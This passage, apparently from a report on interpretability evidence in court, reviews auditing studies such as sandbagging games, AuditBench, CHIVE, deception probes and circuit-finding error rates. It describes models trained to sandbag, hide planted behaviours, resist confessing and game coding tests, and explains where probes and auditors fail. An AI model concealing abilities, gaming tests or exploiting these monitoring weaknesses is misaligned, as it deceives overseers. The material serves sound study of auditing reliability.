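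The successful teams could also search the training data, so the outcome doesn't show how much the internals contributed. It also gives only a weak estimate of the error rate, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 25%, and all four attempts were on one model. That model did have a hidden objective, so the game could not measure how often a team would report one in a model that had none.

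*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include innocent models. One team, working with the UK AI Security Institute, prepared two models that sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during a test, and three that did not. It also gave some of the models harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception.

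The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three innocent models of sandbagging, each with more than 90% confidence, and named one of the two actual sandbaggers as the only model fit for release. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models further, it classified two of the five correctly and still accused two innocent models.

The prompting methods were mostly responsible for the errors. The probes correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers, but the double negatives also set them off, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Three false alarms out of three is a very poor result, but it is compatible with any true rate above about 37%, and the people who prepared the models were trying to cause false alarms. Taylor and colleagues accept that one team of investigators and ten models, including five from a practice game, are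 not enough to establish an error rate. The rules also encouraged overconfidence, because a catch counted only if the team was at least 90% sure. An expert whose client wants a definite answer is under similar pressure.

### AuditBench

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In AuditBench (February 2026), Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent that starts afresh each time. They trained copies of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

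The agent questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI model marked the run as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers compared 13 set-ups, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 that each added a tool. They ran each set-up 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without touching the model's internals. It had another AI model write a variety of opening passages for the target to continue, and the continuations often gave the behaviour away. Five of the tools read or altered internals, and their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

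| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Success stayed at about 34% | Success fell by 3.8 points |

Sparse autoencoders, the tool that the patient's analyst used, gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped with some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent found this behaviour in one run out of 16 using ordinary chat. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features about AI governance, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in eight runs. With two prompting-only tools, it succeeded in 15.

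A tool could also produce good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. In other runs, the agent followed false evidence. When the agent used a tool that pushes a model's activations towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. Success with that tool fell to 22.3%. A study that tested only the tool would miss both kinds of mistake, so researchers need to test the tool and its user together, as PCAST required for forensic examiners.

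The scoring overstates how useful these tools would be in court. If every successful run contained one right guess and nine wrong ones, only about 6% of all guesses were right, even with the best tool. The true share may be higher, because several guesses can describe the same behaviour and the original model had quirks that nobody planted. Still, an expert who gave a court ten possible causes, one of them correct, would not have identified the cause. Someone who never looked at the model could also score a few hits by listing common faults, since most such lists would include flattery.

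A more serious problem for a court is that all 56 models had a planted behaviour, so an agent would not be penalised for reporting a fault in every model it examined. AuditBench therefore measures how often an investigator finds a real fault, but it provides no false positive rate.

The number of runs also overstates how much evidence there is. If all 896 were independent, the 35.5% figure would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But some behaviours were much easier to find than others. Ordinary chat revealed a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. If runs on the same model always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be about 13 points.

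### CHIVE and failures that nobody planted

In the hospital case, everyone knows what the chatbot did, but the dispute is about why. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested interpretability tools on that kind of question, using mistakes that nobody had planted. Their automated procedure, CHIVE, runs a language model on real users' prompts, flags unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that generates random numbers and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

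Each experiment tested whether a certain edit would substantially change how often the model made a certain mistake, which gave the researchers a claim with a known answer. They counted the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by 15 or less, and they dropped everything in between. The false claims were plausible, because CHIVE had selected each one for testing. After the researchers removed vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained, 682 true and 612 false.

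Another AI model, the predictor, read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some trials, it could also consult one of three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder, an "activation oracle" that answers questions about activations, or a "natural-language autoencoder" that describes them in prose. The researchers scored the predictor by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

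| What the predictor could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. The researchers got the same result with a second target model, with predictors from two other companies, and after an AI agent spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools. The score of one of the other predictors, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

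Karvonen and colleagues also report the predictor's accuracy on true and false claims separately, which gives something close to the error rates a court needs. Using the conversation alone, the predictor accepted 26% of the false claims and rejected 27% of the true ones. With the natural-language autoencoder, it accepted 19% of the false claims but rejected 37% of the true ones. The tool made the predictor reject more claims of both kinds without making it better at telling them apart. Even the lower false positive rate of 19% is nearly four times PCAST's limit of 5%, although the predictor had to answer every question and an expert could decline the hard ones.

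The researchers chose these tools because the tools had worked in earlier auditing games. They think this was because training a model to have one narrow quirk leaves an obvious trace. In a game where a model has to keep a word secret, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. Naturally occurring mistakes usually have an ordinary cause in the prompt. The tools generally detected both that part of the prompt and the mistake, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims.

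A plausible description can also mislead. When a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers. Because xqc is one, the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. The label "make up for missed doses" could mislead the patient's analyst in the same way.

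Some researchers defend such tools as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older AI models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. In these four cases, an investigator could probably have reached the hypothesis without looking inside the model.

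The study excluded activation patching, steering and all other methods that change the model. Using one of them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to forecast. CHIVE's results therefore cast doubt on an analyst's conclusion about why the chatbot gave its answer if the analyst inferred it from a list of active features. They don't show how often an analyst would be wrong after suppressing feature 4,812 and measuring the effect. CHIVE also covers only failures that someone can explain by editing the prompt, and an investigator with access to the chatbot should try editing the prompt before using any of these tools.

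The hospital's chatbot falls between AuditBench's models and CHIVE's. The vendor fine-tuned it on a narrow set of documents, which may have left a trace like those left by planted behaviours, but nobody deliberately taught it to double doses. If the cause was a phrase in the patient's question or the hospital's standing instructions, the tools might well detect the phrase but fail to connect it to the advice.

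### False alarms from deception probes

The patient's lawyers might also argue that the chatbot "knew" its advice was wrong, and offer a deception probe as proof. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured false positives for such probes by testing two published ones for Llama 3.3 70B on texts in which the model was not deceiving anyone.

| What the model was doing | False positive rate |
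|---|---|
| Being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only", or reciting a lie as an actor | 87–100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | 96% for one probe, 4% for the other |
| Speaking as an alien, or paraphrasing or translating someone else's lie | Below 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to false statements, role-play or the subject of deception, and cannot identify an intention to deceive. The rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose texts that were likely to fool a probe. They also applied both probes to complete responses, although the developers had trained one of them on unfinished statements. The same approach would still be useful in the hospital case, where an expert could try the probe on a correct answer that warns patients never to double a dose. If the probe reacts to that answer too, it is probably detecting the topic.

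A probe's false positive rate also depends on the threshold for an alarm, so an expert who reports only the AUROC hasn't given the error rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents and reported an AUROC of 0.979, where 1 is perfect. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns in a conversation raised an alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the conversations that involved falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. These false alarm rates are per turn. If an analyst treats a conversation as deceptive whenever any turn raises an alarm, a 2% rate per turn will produce a false alarm in about a third of innocent conversations with 20 independent turns.

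Better probes may be possible. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on a wider variety of falsehoods, and they worked well on models that were lying about a hidden goal, where earlier probes had failed. But a court should ask what the training labels meant. Some developers train a probe to distinguish models told to be honest from models told to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that such probes did not consistently identify lies. They could distinguish the two instructions even when the model's response contained nothing that could be true or false.

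### Circuits with a known answer

Researchers can measure how often circuit-finding methods are wrong by training a model to use a known circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared such methods on four tasks and five models. They trained one of the models to use a circuit they had specified for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Because they knew which connections belonged to the circuit, they could penalise a method for missing real connections and for reporting false ones.

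*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods on 16 cases from InterpBench, a collection of small models with known circuits. It scores each method by the number of connections that differ between the circuit the method reported and the true one. This score combines missed and false connections, so it doesn't give a false positive rate. A court would want the two reported separately, because even one false connection could matter greatly if it linked the harmful advice to one defendant's documents. The InterpBench models are also far simpler than a commercial chatbot.

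Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so Mueller and colleagues scored the methods there by faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's behaviour the circuit preserves when they replace the values of everything outside it:

faithfulness = (*m*_circuit − *m*_empty) / (*m*_model − *m*_empty)

Here *m* is the difference between the logits for two competing answers, and *m*_empty is its value for the empty circuit, in which every component is replaced. If *m* is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the proposed circuit, the faithfulness is 0.75.

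A faithfulness score can rank the wrong circuit higher, and it is not an error rate. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used four automated methods to find circuits in ordinary language models. They then compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to see which better reproduced the model's answers to new prompts. Depending on the method, a standard faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

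One reason is that replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. A circuit may score well because it works well on those artificial inputs. Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 of the cases where the worse circuit had scored higher, and the ranking reversed in 96. The error rate also depends on which replacement values are used. In one set of circuits for comparing years, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the researchers used values from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they used zeros.

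MIB also tested methods for locating a concept inside a model. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's own neurons, while a method that learned from labelled examples did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition improved on these results with non-linear methods. Sutter and colleagues' proof about complex maps is a reason for caution about those improvements, though MIB's private test questions give some protection.

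### How many clean trials are enough?

AuditBench's models could supply half of a better study. Suppose researchers added 56 clean models, which they had trained by the same methods on harmless material, and an investigator using a sparse autoencoder accused none of them. By the formula for a study without errors, the upper 95% bound on the false positive rate would be

1 − 0.05^(1/56) ≈ 5.2%

or about 1 in 19. That is just above PCAST's limit of 5%, and three more clean models would bring it below. Matching the FBI fingerprint study's bound of 1 in 306 would take far more:

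*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/306) ≈ 915

The investigator would have to complete all 915 clean trials without a false alarm. A single false alarm would raise the number required to about 1,450.

A civil court might not need such a low rate. Suppose the tool detects a true cause half the time and has a false positive rate of 5.2%. If other evidence makes a suspected cause 50% likely, a positive result raises that to about 91%. If the suspected cause is one of ten equally likely causes, a positive result raises its probability from 10% to only about 52%, which barely meets the preponderance standard. The same false positive rate could therefore be low enough for choosing between the vendor's documents and the hospital's instructions but far too high for searching thousands of features.

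Running 900 trials is affordable. AuditBench made almost that many runs for each set-up, and Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a complete CHIVE investigation costs $1 to $2. Making the trials independent is harder. If researchers tested each of the 56 clean models 16 times and runs on the same model always agreed, the bound would stay at 5.2% despite the 896 trials. CHIVE's 612 false claims have a similar weakness, because they all concern one model.

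### Designing a proper error-rate study

A study that could support testimony in the hospital case would need two kinds of control. One is a model with no fault, to test whether analysts report faults that don't exist. The other is a model that gives bad advice for a reason unrelated to the suspected cause. The second is closer to the dispute, because the hospital's chatbot certainly gave bad advice and the analyst might blame the wrong party for it. Researchers could fine-tune a chatbot on harmless medical documents, use its standing instructions to make it give bad advice, and count how often analysts blame the documents.

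Neither the analysts nor whoever marks their answers should know how many models are clean, or which ones. AuditBench's agent knew it was looking for a planted behaviour, so it had no reason to consider that there might be none. In a better study, each analyst would give a single answer, with "no cause found" as an option, and state any cause precisely enough for someone else to check it. The researchers would decide in advance how to score partly correct answers.

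Natural failures are harder to include because their causes aren't known in advance. CHIVE identifies causes by editing prompts, but that works only when the cause is in the prompt. If the suspected cause is in the training data, researchers would have to retrain the model without that data. Doing this for many models would be expensive, so a realistic study would probably combine many planted faults with fewer natural ones. It should report results for the two separately, because a tool that does well only on the planted faults may be detecting traces of how researchers planted them.

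The study should also test the whole method the expert plans to use in court. For the patient's analyst, that means finding a feature, labelling it, suppressing it and drawing a conclusion about the original answer. CHIVE had to exclude interventions because its answer key came from similar experiments on the prompt. A study could allow them if its answer key came from retraining.

Finally, the test models have to resemble the one in the case. In AuditBench, averaged across all the tools, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The researchers had built both types from Llama 3.3 70B and planted the same 14 behaviours, changing only the training method. For the hospital case, the closest match would be other versions of the vendor's chatbot, fine-tuned by the vendor's usual process on different batches of documents. The vendor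 could make these more easily than anyone else, but it is also a likely defendant, so someone with no stake in the outcome should choose the faults and keep the answers.

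## Would a second analyst reach the same explanation?

An error rate measured on one analyst's work is of little use to a court if another competent analyst, given the same chatbot, would reach a different answer. PCAST therefore asked that methods be repeatable and reproducible as well as accurate, and the *Daubert* factors include standards that control how experts apply a technique.

Rerunning software with the same settings and random seed is a weak test of repeatability, because it will normally return the same result. A more useful test is for the patient's analyst to run the same method on a fresh sample of questions about missed doses. A test of reproducibility should give a second analyst the chatbot, the log and the question to be answered, but not the first analyst's notes.

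Two analysts may reach different explanations because they used different settings. Each must choose which questions to compare, how to disable a component, how to score the effect and how large an effect must be to count. Published studies support several options for each choice. A forensic laboratory would limit these choices with a written procedure, but interpretability has no equivalent. According to Lan and colleagues, the field has developed without widely enforced standards for auditing experiments. Interpretability evidence therefore does badly on the *Daubert* factor concerning standards, and how much this matters depends on how much the explanation changes with the settings.

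### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured that movement for circuits. The model was GPT-2 small, an often-studied language model from 2019, and the task, as in one of MIB's tests, was to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Mahale combined seven versions of the circuit search, seven ways of disabling parts of the model, four kinds of altered prompt, four metrics, three thresholds for choosing a circuit's size, two prompt styles and five random samples of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, so a competent analyst could have defended any of them. Mahale also fixed the plan before running the main analysis.

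One version of the search crashed every time, which cut the planned 18,480 combinations to 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the network it mainly lay and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. A company might file this kind of statement under the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work.

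| Statement about the same behaviour | Share of analyses |
|---|---|
| Early layers, distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderate | 8.7% |
| Six other statements combined | 21.7% |

Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The two most common statements contradict each other about where the behaviour comes from. The median pair of circuits behind the statements shared only 4% of their connections.

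### The flip rate and the acceptance rule

The 73.2% figure is what Mahale calls the flip rate, the chance that two different analyses disagree. If *N* analyses produce conclusions, and *n*_c of them reach conclusion *c*, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ *n*_c(*n*_c − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

Suppose ten analysts examine the hospital's chatbot. Six blame the vendor's documents, three blame the hospital's standing instructions and one blames the underlying model. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick a first analyst and then a second. The two agree in 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 of them and disagree in the other 54, so the flip rate is 54/90, or 60%.

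The proposed acceptance rule uses a simpler number, the share of analyses that reach the commonest conclusion. A regulator chooses a tolerance α and accepts the conclusion if

share of the commonest conclusion ≥ 1 − α

Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. Even at 20%, eight of the ten analysts would have to agree, so the claim about the vendor's documents fails because only six do. The GPT-2 statement, at 41.1%, fails by a wide margin. An accepted conclusion can still be fairly unstable. If eight analysts blamed the documents and two blamed the instructions, the rule would accept the claim at a tolerance of 20%, but two analysts picked at random would disagree about 36% of the time.

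The rule is practical because nobody has to decide which settings are correct. But whoever lists the defensible settings can raise the share by leaving out those that give a different explanation, or by making the claim vaguer. Mahale's vaguest statement, written for people affected by a system's decisions, had only two possible versions, and the more common one had a share of 72.9%. The rule also measures agreement rather than accuracy, so analysts who relied on the same mislabelled feature could all agree on a wrong explanation.

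The rule also leaves out analyses that found no circuit. If Mahale had counted these 8,279 failures as a conclusion, "no circuit" would have been the most common answer, at 52.3%, and the share for "early layers, distributed" would have fallen to 19.6%. One metric almost always yielded a circuit, while another failed in 78% of cases. The remedy is to publish all the counts, as with inconclusive answers in firearms studies.

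### How much of the disagreement is about size?

Differences in circuit size explain much of the flip rate. The statement included the circuit's size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections depending on the settings. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. Also removing size from the statement brought the rate to 27.1%, still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance.

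That lower figure is an average across circuit sizes. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always produced the same statement, but a circuit of 10,000 contains nearly a third of the model's connections, so locating the behaviour there explains little. At every smaller size, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%.

The statement flipped 27.5% of the time among the circuits, compared with 42.3% among random sets of connections of equal size. The search methods were therefore detecting something about the model, but not consistently enough for the proposed rule.

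Standardising any one setting would still leave a high flip rate. Fixing the metric reduced the overall rate from 73.2% to 59.4%, and fixing any other single choice reduced it by about three percentage points or less. The choice of random sample made almost no difference.

The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale says it is not obvious whether larger models would do better or worse. Mahale registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160m, which has a different design, but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026. Mahale does not seem to have released any results since.

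These statements also differ from the ones a court needs. The patient doesn't care whether the circuit lies in early or late layers, as long as every version leads back to the vendor's update. The court would need the flip rate for the disputed conclusion, such as whether the documents or the instructions caused the failure, and that rate could be much higher or lower than Mahale's. Mahale tested only methods for finding circuits, so the study doesn't show how much the answer changes when an analyst suppresses a single feature.

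### Settings that change the question

Some settings change what an experiment measures. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested a published circuit for choosing the right name. Its discoverers had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for that name. Other reasonable procedures gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The score depended on whether the researchers disabled whole components or single connections, what values they substituted, and whether they did so at every word of the prompt.

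The result even depended on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one on one prompt and 1 point above it on another, while the circuit scores it 2 points above on both. An analyst who averages these margins before dividing the circuit's by the model's gets 2/2.5, or 80%. An analyst who calculates a percentage for each prompt gets 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Both calculations are defensible, but only the second makes the circuit look stronger than the full model.

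To find out which procedure was right, Miller and colleagues used tiny models that researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training. In one of them, a certain connection carried only the positions of the words, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection seems not to belong to the circuit, but replacing it with zero removes the position information, so the connection does belong. Earlier researchers had concluded that three circuit-finding algorithms made mistakes on these models, but they had defined the correct circuit by one procedure and run the algorithms with the other. When Miller and colleagues used the same procedure for both, all three algorithms found the correct circuit.

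Two experts who disagree about the chatbot may likewise be answering different questions. One may have looked for what makes it say "double" rather than "skip", and the other for what makes it give dosing advice at all. The experts should use settings that suit whichever question matters to the dispute. If several settings suit it equally well, they should try them all and report how much the answer changes.

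### The same settings on new prompts

An analyst who keeps every setting fixed may still get a different circuit from a different sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much each connection in GPT-2 small mattered on individual prompts. For a typical connection, the effect varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With a fast approximation that many circuit-finding tools use, the variation was often larger than the average.

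The researchers then drew 100 random resamples of the original prompts and used each one to search for a circuit. They measured overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 connections each have about that overlap if they share 72. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

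Circuits were less stable in two versions of Llama, with a billion parameters each, than in GPT-2 small. In one of the Llama models, changing the settings reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to as little as 0.07. These results suggest that circuits found in a commercial chatbot may also be unstable.

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They describe this threshold as tentative, and an assessor should treat it as tentative too, because circuits with little overlap sometimes perform equally well. When the task was to predict a later year than the one in the prompt, six of seven settings produced circuits with almost identical error rates, although some of those circuits shared very few connections.

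### Can different circuits do the same job?

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that differences between circuits often don't reflect how a model works. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, in which a model that has read "A B C D" and later "A B C" should continue with "D". They varied how common the words were and ran each search three times on fresh data. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same kind of words. Yet each circuit did about as well on the others' test data as on its own. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared under most conditions accounted for nearly all of the circuits' performance.

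Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable routes through the network, a practical case of non-identifiability. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to answer in two ways, by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table. This time, the parts specific to one circuit did not help with the other task.

Mahale rejects this explanation for the GPT-2 circuits. If the circuits were interchangeable, they should succeed and fail on the same examples, but their successes overlapped barely more than they would by chance. However, a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so they are poor evidence about whether good circuits are interchangeable.

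Mahale also used fast, gradient-based searches. When Makou and colleagues tried a search of this type on their four larger models, the circuits it found recovered 2–15% of each model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from a slower method recovered 79–99%. Some of the instability Mahale measured may therefore come from weak search methods.

The evidence that the circuits are interchangeable is also incomplete. In those four models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. But their average accuracy was between 88% and 96%, and circuits that accurate would agree about 79–92% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. The tests of circuits on each other's data are better evidence, though they show equal performance, which doesn't necessarily mean an identical mechanism.

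In the hospital case, an expert should therefore say "a circuit" and not "the circuit". An assessor should also compare the experts' conclusions before comparing their diagrams, because two circuits that share most of their connections may still implicate different defendants.

### Two accounts of one small network

Analysts can disagree for reasons other than settings. Lan and colleagues describe two conflicting peer-reviewed studies of the same kind of network on the same task. The network had a single hidden layer and learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so researchers could test all 14,400 possible inputs.

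*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and concluded instead that the network sorts rearrangements into sets, such as all those that send the first object to fifth place, and uses membership of these sets to eliminate wrong answers. Most of the earlier evidence fitted this account equally well. Apart from one trivial case, they found no sign that the network multiplied matrices. When they altered the network in several ways, it behaved as they had predicted.

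Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both earlier papers had correctly described individual neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons worked together. Their account combined the two descriptions and added structure that both had missed.

Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it will be accurate without trying every input. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and used each explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. With the explanation based on sets, they could guarantee nothing for any of the networks. With the new explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, but nothing for about half. A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the method of proof may set the minimum too low. Still, Wu and colleagues claim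 to understand only about half the networks they examined.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments that had seemed to confirm the second account on a network that this account could not describe, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. This is their most worrying result for a court, because it shows that an expert can correctly predict the outcome of several interventions and still have the wrong explanation.

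The paper that reconciled the two accounts came twenty months after the first paper. A computer can test every input to such a network in about two seconds, but nobody can test every question a patient might ask a chatbot. A protocol that fixed every setting wouldn't have prevented this dispute, because much of the same evidence supported both accounts. A second group exposed the disagreement by analyzing the network from scratch.

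### What an assessor should demand

Before running the tests that will support the testimony, the patient's analyst should write a protocol that specifies the question, the intervention, the metric, the threshold and the result that would count as finding nothing. Someone else should hold a dated copy. If the analyst later departs from the protocol, they should report when and why, and whether they decided to do so before or after seeing the result, as Mahale did.

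The report should also list every setting, including the chatbot version, the comparison questions, the values used to replace a feature, the random seeds and the software. The analyst should give a reason for each choice that could affect the conclusion, and list the runs that crashed or found nothing. Without this information, a hospital's expert who gets a different result can't tell whether it reflects a mistake, a different question or ordinary variation.

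A second analyst should first investigate the chatbot without seeing the original analyst's explanation, to test whether someone else would reach it. The second analyst should then follow the original protocol exactly, to test whether the reported results can be reproduced. Neither analyst should know which answer the paying side wants, because that knowledge can sway their many judgement calls. If they still disagree, they should run an experiment that can distinguish between their explanations.

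Finally, the analyst should report how much the answer changes with the method. The patient's analyst could run 36 analyses by combining three sets of comparison questions, two ways of suppressing the feature, two metrics and three thresholds. The report could then give the flip rate and how many of the 36 implicated the feature, implicated something else or found nothing. Running thousands of variations on a large model may take too much computation. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of processor time to extract their circuits, and their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

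Meeting all these demands would not prove the explanation right. Lan and colleagues warn that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and a percentage can do the same. If 29 of the 36 analyses identify the feature as the cause, the resulting figure of about 80% describes how sensitive the conclusion is to the settings. An expert who presents it as the probability that the feature caused the overdose overstates the result, because the analyses are overlapping tests of one chatbot, chosen by one analyst. A juror may also mistake the figure for that probability and conclude that the explanation easily meets the preponderance standard.

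## Testing claims that trace a failure to training data

The hospital's analyst blames the batch of documents that the vendor added in the update. Testing that claim closely resembles applying the law's but-for test, because the analyst must determine whether the chatbot would still have told the patient to double her dose if the vendor had trained it without the batch. An analyst can estimate the answer with a formula or find out by retraining the model without the documents.

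Training-data attribution resembles the but-for test but differs in two ways. Most attribution scores estimate how much a document changes the likelihood of an answer, whereas the but-for test depends on whether the chatbot would have given that answer at all without the document. A document can make "double" slightly more likely without changing what the patient reads. Courts also compare what the vendor did with what it should have done. A careful vendor might have corrected the batch instead of leaving it out, and a chatbot trained on the corrected documents may behave differently from one trained without the batch.

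### Deriving the influence function

The best-known formula is the influence function. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) traces it to robust statistics, the study of how much unusual observations distort a result.

A model's loss on a piece of text, *L*, is high when the model gives that text a low probability. With *n* training examples *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss:

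(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ)

Suppose an analyst gives one example, *z*, a little extra weight ε:

(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ) + ε *L*(*z*, θ)

Setting ε to zero changes nothing, and setting it to −1/*n* removes the example. At the minimum, the slope of this total is zero for every parameter. Writing ∇*L* for the list of slopes (the gradient), this means that

(1/*n*) Σ ∇*L*(*z*ᵢ, θ) + ε ∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0

If ε moves slightly away from zero, the parameters have to move too, to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating the equation shows how fast they move:

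*H* (dθ/dε) + ∇*L*(*z*) = 0, so dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*H* is the Hessian, a grid of numbers that describes how the average loss curves around the minimum. Where the loss curves gently, a small push moves the parameters a long way.

Let *q* be the answer that the analyst wants to explain. By the chain rule, its loss changes at the rate −∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*). Multiplying by −1/*n* gives the estimated effect of removing the example:

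change in loss on *q* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

A positive result means the chatbot would have been less likely to give the answer if it had not been trained on the example. Some papers, including Zhu and Cangelosi's, instead report the effect of giving the example more weight, which reverses the sign. An assessor should therefore check which version an expert has used.

The formula works well on simple problems. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, its training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and its loss on each number *x* is ½(*x* − θ)². Training sets θ to the average, which is 3. Removing the 6 lowers the average to 2, a shift of −1. The influence function estimates the shift as ¼ × (3 − 6) = −0.75. For an average of *n* examples, the estimated shift is always (*n* − 1)/*n* of the true one, so with 1,000 examples it is 0.1% too small.

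### Why the formula suits language models badly

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and that removing the example is a small change. Developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches a minimum, and its loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. *H* may then have no inverse, or its inverse may give misleading results.

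Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual repair. The analyst replaces *H* with an approximation that never curves downwards, then adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, a step called damping. This makes the calculation stable but changes its result. In a direction where the curvature is 0.01, the formula multiplies a document's effect by 100, but with damping of 0.1 it multiplies it by only about 9. Where the curvature is 10, the same damping makes almost no difference. Damping can therefore change which document ranks first, and the analyst chooses how much to apply. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, cite evidence that such repairs move the estimate away from its intended target, the effect of leaving an example out.

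The Hessian is also enormous. For a model with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, it has more than 15 quadrillion entries, so every practical method approximates it. GradSim, one of the methods that need the least compute, ignores curvature and compares the gradients directly. TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients, and K-FAC breaks it into smaller grids for each layer of the model.

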